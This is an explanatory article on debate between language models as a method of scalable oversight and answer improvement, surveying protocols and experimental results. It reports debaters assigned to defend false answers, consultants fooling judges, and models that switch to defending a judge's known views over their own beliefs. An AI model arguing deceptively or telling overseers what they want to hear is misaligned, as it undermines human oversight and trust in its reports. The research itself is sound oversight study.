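# Adversarial and Cooperative Debate Between Language Models

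## What a debate between language models is, and how protocols differ

A debate between language models is an exchange in which two or more models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, argue about a question before anyone accepts an answer. These models are called debaters. Each debater makes one contribution per round and, from the second round on, can read the others' earlier contributions. The accumulated text is the transcript. Many designs add a judge, a person or another model that reads the transcript and picks an answer, called the verdict. The rules of the exchange are the protocol. Researchers usually use ordinary models as debaters, giving each one the question, the transcript so far and an instruction about its role.

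Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20% and then raises it by 20%. Model A answers that the price is back where it began. Model B answers that it is 4% lower, because 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. B is right. The single point that causes their disagreement, its crux, is the second percentage, which A calculates from the original price and B calculates from the reduced price. Some debate protocols require A to defend its answer to the end, while others expect it to check B's arithmetic and concede.

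*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, found no widely accepted definition of debate between language models. Some of the definitions in the survey require the models to converge on a common answer, one explicitly does not, and another puts a judge in charge.

### Two purposes

Two lines of research with different goals both use the name "debate". In the first, researchers use debate to get better answers. Several models, or several copies of one model, may make different mistakes and catch each other's, so researchers measure whether the group's final answer is right more often than a single model's. The second line of research is about how a person or a weaker model can supervise a system that knows more, a problem called scalable oversight. Here the debaters may well know the answer from the start, so researchers measure how often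 the judge reaches it.

The first line of work on debate was about oversight. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. Language models were still too weak to try this, and the paper's experiment used images of handwritten digits. The second line began in May 2023 with two papers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), copies of a model answer a question independently, read one another's answers and revise their own, without a judge. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) addresses a weakness of self-review, where a model already confident in an answer seldom produces a new idea when asked to reconsider it, by adding a second model instructed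 to disagree.

The purpose of a debate determines which experiments are informative. When the judge is the same model as the debaters and sees the same material, the experiment can show whether a model improves by arguing with itself, but it has little bearing on oversight. For this reason, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, discount their results from debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged between copies of itself on questions with no hidden source text. Irving and colleagues also meant debate as a way to train models, after which a model could state its answer without a debate. Most later experiments only prompt already trained models to argue, which is at best a proxy for training them through debate.

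Debates with the same purpose can use different protocols. For oversight, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a cooperative protocol in which two models look for the crux of their disagreement and either may adopt the other's answer.

### The switches that define a protocol

Five choices do most of the work in telling protocols apart.

Debaters may be assigned a side or choose one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) assigns each debater one of two answers, so one debater always defends a false answer. In the price example, model B could be assigned "back where it began". In the 2018 proposal, each debater stated its own answer, and the two answers could be the same. Kenton and colleagues tried a middle option called open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model gives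 when asked directly and its opponent is assigned the other.

Protocols also differ in the aim they give a debater. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by this aim. In adversarial debate, which the paper calls competitive, a debater tries to raise the probability that the judge picks its answer. In consensus-seeking debate, it tries to raise the probability that the debaters' answers match. In collaborative debate, it tries to reduce uncertainty about the right answer by supplying missing evidence. Only the collaborative aim refers to the right answer. Chen and colleagues note a parallel in Walton and Krabbe's earlier work on human argument, which distinguishes persuasion dialogues from inquiries. These aims describe idealised players, however. In most experiments, the aim is a few sentences in a prompt,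 which a model may follow badly.

Whether a debater may concede depends partly on its aim. Irving and colleagues hold that a debater that switches to a new argument has lost. If Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then proposes Hawaii, Bob should win. They grant that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but the rule is meant for the end of training, when each side already uses the best argument available. A consensus-seeking protocol invites model A to replace its answer with B's. In collaborative debate, A can say that it accepts the 0.96, and any remaining disagreement stays visible to the judge.

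Motger and colleagues extracted 151 protocols from the 141 studies in their survey. A single judge model makes the final decision in 38.4% of the protocols, and the debaters decide collectively in 52.3%. Among the 97 protocols that specify how the decision is made, 46.4% use a majority vote and 20.6% require unanimity. Supporting roles other than the judge are less common. Of all 151 protocols, 21.9% have a summariser, 17.2% a moderator and 6.0% a verifier that checks facts or tests code. These shares probably describe the first line of research better than the second, because the survey's search began from the phrase "multi-agent debate", which oversight researchers use less, and the survey excluded studies with human participants in the debate.

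Protocols also differ in how a debate ends. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that almost all designs include a fixed limit on rounds. Khan and colleagues run three rounds. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let a human judge end the session at any point, but each further round slightly lowers the judge's final score. In the 2018 proposal, the debate ends when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge's certainty is not a reason to stop, because the next statement might overturn it.

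The table shows the usual settings.

| Switch | Adversarial debate | Consensus-seeking debate | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides | The experimenter assigns them | Each debater starts from its own answer | Each debater starts from its own answer |
| Aim | Win the judge's verdict | Reach one common answer | Give the judge true and useful information |
| Concession | No | Yes, by revising the answer | Yes, on points that are correct |
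| Who decides | The judge | The debaters, by agreeing | The judge |
| End | Round limit, or the judge's decision to stop | Agreement, or a round limit | Round limit; no debate if the first answers match |

Protocols can combine adversarial and cooperative elements. Liang and colleagues assign an affirmative and a negative side and ask for "tit for tat", which looks adversarial. But the same prompt states that the objective is to find the correct answer, and the judge may end the debate after any round in which it sees a solution. Chen and colleagues use this protocol as a competitive baseline, which is defensible, though that label alone doesn't convey the debaters' shared aim. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in any such system and regard comparisons between studies as unreliable when papers don't state those decisions.

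### What researchers compare debate with

For the first purpose, the obvious baseline is one model answering alone. But a debate involves several models or several attempts, so part of any gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the arguing. Two other baselines control for this. Self-consistency samples one model several times and takes its most frequent answer, and voting does the same across several models or copies. Self-consistency helps if model A gets the price question wrong only occasionally, but not if A makes the same mistake every time. A vote between A and B doesn't settle the question either, because their different answers tie.

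In Du and colleagues' paper, a single ChatGPT-based model solved 77% of grade-school mathematics problems, a majority vote among copies solved 81%, and a debate among three copies over two rounds solved 85%. Majority voting alone achieved half of the improvement over a single model, and with error margins of about four points on each figure, the other half may be due to chance. Kenton and colleagues cite a later result by Huang and colleagues (2023), who found debate no better than majority voting on reasoning tasks when both used the same number of model responses.

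Oversight research needs different baselines because it tests whether the debaters help the judge. The lower baseline is the judge's accuracy with only the question and the possible answers. If the debaters have a text that the judge lacks, the upper baseline is the accuracy of a judge who can read it. A useful protocol for overseeing better-informed models should raise the judge's accuracy above the lower baseline and toward the upper one. In Khan and colleagues' reading-comprehension experiments, people without the story chose correctly between two answers 60% of the time. In an earlier study, people with the story scored 89% on the same set of hard questions.

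Michael and colleagues added consultancy, in which a single model or person argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant is randomly assigned the right or the wrong answer, and may write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge reads as much as in a debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training models on people's ratings of their output. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training rewards answers that merely sound true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

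Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for a false answer half the time. So they also test open consultancy, where the consultant defends the answer it would have given on its own. Their consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a source text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images, compared with 50% when its answer is assigned.

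A second problem with comparing debate to consultancy is that debate changes two things at once. The judge hears both sides, and the sides answer each other. Double consultancy separates these effects by having two models argue to the judge without seeing each other's text. If debate still does better, the exchange itself explains the gain. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) used such a baseline, and according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how judges fail in oversight, it was the strongest baseline tried in that study. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in preliminary runs with Qwen3.5 models on programming problems, a second consultant made no detectable difference with the larger judge and worsened results with the smaller one. These findings need not conflict, because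 in the programming runs each consultant defended its own answer and the judge marked each answer separately instead of choosing between two opposed cases.

### What the debaters have that the judge lacks

Oversight experiments need debaters who have an advantage over the judge, and there are two ways to create one. The easier way is an information gap, in which the debaters can see material that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories averaging about 6,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The debaters read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations, which could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story per round. Because the stories were invented, general knowledge did not help the judge, and in 91% of the debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

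In a debate with a capability gap, the judge and debaters see the same question, but the debaters are better at answering it. This gap is harder to set up than one based on hidden text, but it is closer to the eventual worry. Kenton and colleagues tested it with mathematics, science and logic questions, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and the weaker Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro among the judges. They regard the hidden-text design as artificial, since future systems will presumably exceed people in reasoning as well as in what they have read. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" Debaters can quote a hidden text to the judge, but they have no similar way to help a judge who cannot follow a proof.

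Motger and colleagues use "base model" for whatever language model plays a role in the debate. Elsewhere in AI research, including in Tillmann's review, the term means a model that has not yet gone through further training such as learning from human feedback. Most of the debaters in these experiments are not base models in that stricter sense. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, use the instruction-trained version of Gemma 7B. "Underlying model" is a clearer term for the first meaning. In 81.5% of the protocols in the survey, all participants in a debate share one underlying model, so the two sides are often the same system with different instructions.

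## How debate with assigned opposing sides works

Two copies of one model would often give the same answer if asked directly, so an adversarial protocol has to make them disagree and keep them disagreeing until the judge has read both cases. The procedure Khan and colleagues used in 2024 became a template, and Kenton and colleagues based their prompts on it where they could.

### From assignment to verdict

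The experimenter first chooses two answers to each question. Khan and colleagues drew their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They kept the right answer and the "best distractor", the wrong answer that earlier readers had marked as the most tempting. Each debater receives one answer, and their instructions are otherwise nearly identical. The researchers advise against telling a debater that its answer is wrong, because a model trained to be honest tends to give up when told this, and any difference in tone may reveal the wrong answer to the judge. Outside an experiment, nobody would know which debater to tell. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so to compare two debaters fairly, the experimenter repeats every question with the answers swapped.

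The debaters then write their arguments, either simultaneously or in sequence. With simultaneous turns, both work from the transcript of earlier rounds, so they write their opening statements independently and start replying to each other in the second round. With sequential turns, the second debater also sees what the first has just written, and it speaks last. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by sequential turns. Their judge saw neither speech until both were submitted, because the debater defending the false answer often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed which answer was false.

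The evidence on speaking order is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debate. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated moral and other subjective questions before a Claude 3.5 Haiku judge. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. Both results can be true because, if the right answer comes second in half of the debates, a preference for the second speaker helps the right side as often as it hurts it, and average accuracy may barely change. The group's next study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), switched to simultaneous turns.

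When debaters have a text that the judge can't see, a program checks their quotations. In Khan and colleagues' version, the program searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels each quotation as verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations, though model judges sometimes believed unverified ones too. This check catches invented quotations but not genuine ones taken out of context, which only the opponent can expose.

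The researchers also tested how much the quotations matter, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. Accuracy fell when the debaters argued without quotations. It rose above that of the full debate when they gave only quotations, so the written arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers kept the arguments because they are easier for people to read and closer to how anyone would use debate in practice.

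Model judges favour longer arguments, so this design limits each argument to 150 words and the whole three-round transcript to 900. Each debater can also reason in a private scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. For the main results, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments per turn, and another copy of it, without access to the story, picked the one it judged most likely to persuade the judge. This method, called best-of-16 sampling, is a substitute for training a debater to win that takes less compute.

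A model judge then reads the transcript twice, the second time with the debaters' order swapped. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts depended most on the order, but even GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after a swap while remaining more than 98% confident. Kenton and colleagues found similar biases, but judging both orders did not significantly change average accuracy. Since the second reading doubles the computation needed for judging, they recommend randomising the order instead.

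The verdict is usually a choice between the two answers, but Michael and colleagues asked their human judges for probabilities. If a judge gives the right answer probability *p* and has continued the debate *t* times, the judge's score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

A judge who continues twice and ends at 80% on the right answer scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. One who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Overstating one's confidence lowers the expected score, so judges do best by reporting honest probabilities. Judges averaged −0.89 when people debated and −1.20 when copies of GPT-4 debated. In the GPT-4 debates, they would have done better on average by stopping immediately at 50%.

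### The price example with assigned sides

Suppose the experimenter assigns "back where it began" to model A and "4% lower" to model B, even though A would also have answered "4% lower" if asked directly. In the first round, A writes that a cut and a rise of the same percentage cancel out. B, writing at the same time, takes a price of 100, cuts it by 20% to 80, then raises it by 20% to 96.

A has read B's calculation and can't find an error, but it isn't allowed to concede. In the second round it argues instead that "raises it by 20%" means 20% of the original price, which would restore the full 20. B, responding to A's opening statement, challenges A to name any starting price at which the two changes cancel. In the third round B answers that a percentage rise applies to the price at the time, which is 80, and 20% of 80 is 16. A insists that ordinary shoppers would read the sentence its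 way. The judge repeats B's multiplication, decides that B's reading is the normal one and rules for B.

The verdict depends on whether the judge can do the arithmetic and recognise A's change of subject as an evasion. A judge who couldn't multiply would have to choose between two confident accounts of what a percentage means, and a quotation check wouldn't help because there is no hidden text.

### Why a false answer should be harder to defend

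The 2018 proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater defending a false answer has to make further false claims, as A did when it had to reinterpret the question, and the opponent needs to expose only one. If this holds in general, the debater with the true answer has the advantage, and training models to win debates would also train them to make claims that survive scrutiny. The formal version of the argument assumes that debaters already play as well as possible, and no debater in these experiments does.

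The hope also depends on conditions that may fail. The opponent has to know enough to find the flaw, and the judge has to recognise a good refutation. Confusing the judge or dragging out the debate must not be a winning strategy. There also has to be some evidence that neither side can fake. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. Finally, the debate has to last long enough for the debaters to reply to each other. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could reply.

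Khan and colleagues tested the hope by measuring whether a debater is more persuasive with the right answer than with the wrong one. They ran a tournament among 20 variants of four models on the QuALITY stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and gave each variant an Elo rating, the measure that chess players use. A debater rated *E*₁ beats one rated *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)),

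so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Models had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Consultants showed the reverse pattern: as they became more persuasive, the judge's accuracy fell, because no opponent corrected the ones arguing for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for the right answer across their tasks, but not a clear tendency for it to grow with skill.

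### The reading-comprehension experiments

The first experiments on QuALITY, in 2022, found no benefit from debate. People, rather than language models, wrote and judged the arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers read the stories and wrote one short argument for each of two answers, with up to three supporting excerpts. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the arguments as well. The excerpts improved accuracy, but the arguments had no clear effect. The researchers suspected this was because the two arguments were written independently, so neither pointed out the other's weaknesses.

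A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore added a round of counter-arguments. Sixteen judges, selected for their performance in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with only the story and excerpts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The drop was not statistically significant, nor was any other effect of the arguments on accuracy.

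Michael and colleagues obtained the first positive result a year later, after changing several things at once. Their judges could not open the story, but they could question the debaters and continue the debate until they were ready to decide. The 19 participants, who both debated and judged, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The judges were right in 84% of the debates between people and 74% of the human consultancies (p = 0.04). Part of this difference may have arisen because the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the group of debaters changed over that time.

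When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies, a difference easily explained by chance. GPT-4 argued weakly in the debates. 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it much lower at engaging with its opponent. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), whereas human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled their judge 40% of the time. Because GPT-4 was so unconvincing when defending wrong answers, these results make consultancy look safer than it would be with a more skilled deceiver.

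Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit from debate when the debaters used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, with best-of-16 sampling. In their human study, 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of the four models tried as judges, would have reached 92.5% if it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between an uninformed and an informed judge. Letting human judges ask the debaters questions did not change their accuracy.

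| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People with five minutes' access to the story | 75% with story and excerpts | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People without the story | 74% with consultancy | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People without the story | 80% with consultancy | 78% |
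| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People without the story | 60% unaided, 78% with consultancy | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models without the story | 48% unaided, 54% with consultancy | 76% |

The failures of 2022 are fairly easy to reconcile with the later successes because the studies made different comparisons. The 2022 control groups had the story and the excerpts, so those studies tested whether written arguments add anything to quoted evidence. Khan's unaided judges had neither, so much of the gain from debate may come simply from seeing parts of the story. The quotation-only test fits this explanation, since the model judge did best when the debaters quoted the story without arguing. But quoted evidence alone doesn't explain why debate beat consultancy, because consultants quote the story too. Consultancy has no opponent to supply the passages that a consultant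 leaves out. In Michael and colleagues' study, 52% of the errors in human consultancies involved a judge failing to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant.

It is less clear that the debaters' replies to each other matter. If refutation were the main reason debate helps judges, extra rounds should help, and they generally don't. In Khan and colleagues' tests, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo got markedly worse after that. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. When debaters take their turns simultaneously, a one-round debate contains no replies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, whose debaters learned by arguing against copies of themselves, tests the effect of replies more directly by comparing debate with double consultancy. On the questions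 the paper classes as easy, judges were right 82.5% of the time with debate and 82.2% with double consultancy. On the hard ones, the figures were 65.7% and 62.0%. The exchange itself therefore added 0.3 percentage points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones.

Better debaters could have improved the results. Khan and colleagues read every transcript that led a human judge to the wrong answer. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question.

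### When the judge sees everything the debaters see

The results so far come from one task in which the judge cannot read the text. Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks with 128 questions each, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. Three tasks had an article hidden from the judge, five tested mathematics, logic, science or general knowledge without an article, and one used questions with images. Debate beat consultancy throughout. On the tasks with a hidden article, it also beat the judge's unaided answers, except when the judge was Gemma 7B, the weakest. But every judge did best when it could read the article.

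Without the hidden article, the effect of debate depended on the judge. Gemma 7B was less accurate with debate than alone, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, also did worse. GPT-3.5 improved (p = 0.037), while the apparent change for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been chance (p = 0.1). The researchers consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative cases because both are weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. They conclude that debate gave these two judges a small benefit or none.

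Khan and colleagues had already found the same problem. When copies of GPT-4 debated each other, a GPT-4 judge was less accurate than the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Debates by GPT-4 also didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on general-knowledge questions. A judge with some prior knowledge of the question can ignore the transcript, while a judge that hasn't seen the story being debated has to rely on it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training also plays a part, because models are trained to answer questions far more often than to judge debates. If so, training models to judge could help.

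Later work has narrowed this finding. Carro and colleagues (2026) cite new evidence that, without an information gap, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In their own experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological topics. Debate led to a significant improvement for human judges but had mixed results when weaker models were the judges. This supports the older finding that debate can help people, and extends it to debates without a hidden text, but it doesn't show that debate reliably helps model judges.

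### Letting one debater choose its side

Random assignment is convenient for experiments but unlike ordinary use, where a model would normally defend its own answer. Kenton and colleagues' open debate variant is meant to be closer to ordinary use, though no debater actually chose a side. The researchers reused their existing debates and treated the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's own answer as the one that had chosen its side. They selected sessions for open consultancy in the same way.

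An opponent helped most when the model's own answer was wrong. Judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice in open debate than in open consultancy, where they tended to agree with the consultant whether or not it was right. However, the opponent sometimes persuaded judges to reject a right choice. Open consultancy gave higher accuracy overall on the tasks with a hidden article, and the two methods were about equal on the other tasks.

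Open debate's advantage over open consultancy when the model chooses a wrong answer needn't raise the judge's overall accuracy. If the model chooses correctly on 90% of the questions, losing one percentage point of accuracy on those cancels a gain of nine points on the rest. But overall accuracy may not be the best criterion if the judge's verdicts will be used to train the model, because open consultancy would reward many of the model's mistakes and open debate would reward fewer.

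### Arguing against one's own answer

A model can be assigned a side that contradicts what it would otherwise say. Khan and colleagues found that debaters defending a wrong answer often conceded despite their instructions, and rewording the prompts did not fix this on general-knowledge and mathematics questions. These concessions distort the results. If the debater with the wrong answer always gave up, the judge would be right every time, but researchers would learn nothing about how well debate works when a debater persists in lying. This is another reason the researchers preferred stories with a tempting wrong option, since a long story usually contains passages that seem to support it.

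A debater can also partly concede by keeping its assigned wording while shifting toward the opponent's meaning. To prevent this, Carro and colleagues required debaters in their 2026 experiments to keep to one consistent line of reasoning. For example, a debater defending a false claim about supersonic aircraft policy also had to maintain the broader falsehood behind it, that such aircraft never existed.

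Their 2025 study measured the effect of belief more directly. The researchers asked each of the four debater models 300 subjective questions five times, took the most frequent answer as the model's belief, and dropped every question on which a model's answer changed with the wording. On the remaining 145 questions, each model argued both for and against its own position. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their own position. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

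Another serious explanation is that a debater arguing for its own belief wins because the judge already agrees with it. Language models tend to learn from similar material and may share many opinions. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same position in about 85% of the repeated debates on a question, whoever was arguing, and the researchers concluded that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the study could measure who won but not whether the judge was correct. When a different judge, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing which side the model believed, it rated the ones against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply argue badly for positions they reject.

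Even if the advantage is real, it comes from believing the answer, so a debater that sincerely holds a false answer would benefit just as much. Letting models pick their side also doesn't guarantee that they argue for what they believe. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own, the model often chose to defend the judge's position instead, though it rarely switched when it knew nothing about the judge.

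## How cooperative protocols work

Debaters in a cooperative protocol may concede, so they can settle a disagreement before a judge rules on it. But they can also persuade each other of the same mistake, leaving nobody to argue against it. Adversarial debate guards against this because the judge always reads two opposed cases, even when the debate is one-sided. Consensus-seeking debate, collaborative debate and disagreement resolution manage the risk of shared mistakes in different ways.

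### Consensus-seeking debate

Du and colleagues use a short procedure with no assigned sides:

1. Each debater answers the question without seeing any other answer.
2. A program copies the other debaters' answers, including their reasoning, into each debater's next prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. The program repeats step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

Most of the experiments used two rounds and three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a ChatGPT model from early 2023. The procedure needs no access to a model's internals, so it works with any model that accepts and returns text.

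In the price example, A reads B's calculation and corrects its own mistake about the second percentage. B reads A's answer, rechecks its multiplication and keeps its result. Both now answer "4% lower", so no judge is needed.

The debaters in these experiments almost always reached agreement, but the procedure does not guarantee it. When debaters still disagree at the end, an implementation needs another rule, usually a majority vote on the final answers. One reason to use three debaters rather than two is to avoid a tie.

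Debaters can also revise their answers in stages. In one problem, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One debater began with a total of 225 and the other with 595, the correct total. After reading the correct solution, the first debater accepted that there were 140 rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the number of emeralds and got 560. It reached 595 in the next round.

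Debaters can also find an answer that none of them had at the start, which a vote on their first answers could not produce. ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, debated how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB per minute if a 20-minute restart interrupts it at 40% and forces it to start over. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT added the 40 minutes already spent, the restart and a full 100-minute download, and reached the correct total of 160 minutes.

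The wording of the prompt affects how readily debaters yield to one another. Du and colleagues compared two prompts, one telling debaters to update their answers based on the others' opinions and one presenting those opinions as additional advice. With the "advice" wording, debaters yielded less readily and took longer to agree, but their final answers were better. The researchers found the models rather agreeable in general and suspected that training on instructions or human feedback was the cause.

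On arithmetic problems, accuracy rose with the number of debate rounds up to four and then levelled off. In long debates, the models tended to focus on the most recent answers. With five or more debaters, the combined answers no longer fitted in the prompt, so a model summarised them first.

Consensus works differently when the answer is a list of facts. When copies of the model wrote biographies of computer scientists, they often gave different dates and institutions. During the debate, they tended to drop or correct the facts they disagreed about. This makes a biography more accurate if most of the disputed facts are invented, but it can remove a true fact that only one copy included.

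### Collaborative debate

Chen and colleagues designed their protocol, ColMAD (Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate), mainly for error detection. The debaters see a task and another model's response to it, and must decide whether the response contains an error. The procedure is:

1. Two debaters, usually with different underlying models, each decide independently.
2. If their answers match, that answer is final and no debate takes place.
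3. If the answers differ, each debater defends its own and looks for points that the other has missed.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

In the main experiments, the judge is the same model as the first debater.

The debaters therefore start from opposed positions, as in adversarial debate, but follow different instructions. In a private scratchpad, each debater devises two to four checks that could decide between the answers and applies them to both sides. In its public argument, it reports which side passes each check and supports its claims with quotations. It also states the opponent's strongest correct point and either accepts it or explains where it stops applying. Finally, the debater names one way its argument could be wrong, gives an answer and states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

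Some of these instructions conflict. A debater must defend a particular answer but also converge on the best-supported conclusion, and it may name either answer in the last line of its argument. A debater that has lost the argument could reasonably keep defending its side or switch. Either way, the judge makes the final decision.

A program checks the quotations for exact matches, as in the reading-comprehension experiments. The quotations are meant to stop debaters from misstating the task's requirements, which Chen and colleagues often saw in adversarial debates. Unlike in the reading-comprehension experiments, the judge can read the whole task, so the quotations don't supply hidden evidence.

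To fit this protocol, the price example has to become a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model's response contains an error. Suppose the response claims that the price is back where it began. A answers that there is no error, and B answers that there is one. B proposes testing a starting price of 100, which ends at 96. A applies this test to its own answer, reports that the answer fails and accepts B's calculation. A can add that the response would be right if both percentages referred to the original price, while admitting that the question's wording gives little support for this reading. The judge still has to choose between the two answers after these concessions.

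It's unclear how much the individual safeguards contribute. Chen and colleagues removed the quotation system, the confidence statements and the self-audit together from debates between Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini. The average F2, a score out of 100 that gives more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms, fell only from 86.2 to 85.6, less than the typical variation between repeated runs. But the score fell from 89.0 to 84.1 for checking facts against a supplied text, and rose from 79.7 to 82.8 for judging whether a question could be answered. The researchers conclude that the cooperative structure matters more than these additions. The small change in the average supports this, though the safeguards may still be worth keeping when there is a text to check claims against.

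### Disagreement resolution

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* describes a protocol for two debaters who have independently given different answers to a question. Each turn has five steps:

1. Each debater compares the latest arguments and looks for the crux, which may be a disputed premise, a step in the reasoning or a smaller question.
2. It updates its belief about which answer is right.
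3. It retains its own answer or adopts the other debater's.
4. It writes a message explaining its current answer.
5. If the answers now match, the exchange stops. Otherwise another turn begins, up to a maximum of five.

A judge who took no part in the exchange then gives the final answer. If the debaters agree, the judge checks whether their reasoning is coherent and may overrule them. If they disagree, the judge decides whose reasoning is stronger.

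The prompts ask each debater to list every conflict between the two arguments, rather than find a single crux as described above, and to say who has the stronger case on each. A debater can therefore list several minor conflicts and miss the one that matters. After listing the conflicts, the debater gives its reasoning in four to six steps and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.

The price example needs only one turn if both debaters reason well. A identifies that they disagree about whether the second 20% applies to the original or the reduced price, decides that B has the stronger argument, and adopts "4% lower". B considers the same disagreement and keeps its answer. Their answers now match, so the exchange stops and the judge checks the calculation.

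The researchers name four moves, according to whether a debater's answer is right before and after a turn:

- **Persistence:** keeping the right answer.
- **Recovery:** replacing a wrong answer with the right one.
- **Overthinking:** replacing the right answer with a wrong one.
- **Stubbornness:** keeping a wrong answer.

Only someone who already knows the right answer can apply these labels. To the debaters, recovery and overthinking both look like being persuaded. When one debater starts a turn with the right answer and the other with a wrong one, there are four possible results:

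| Debater with the right answer | Debater with the wrong answer | Result of the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Recovery | Both have the right answer |
| Overthinking | Stubbornness | Both have the wrong answer |
| Persistence | Stubbornness | The disagreement continues |
| Overthinking | Recovery | The debaters swap answers and the disagreement continues |

An exchange can therefore end with agreement on the truth, agreement on a wrong answer (an agreement trap), or no agreement after five turns, which the paper calls "disagreement collapse". The paper's version of adversarial debate can end only in disagreement collapse.

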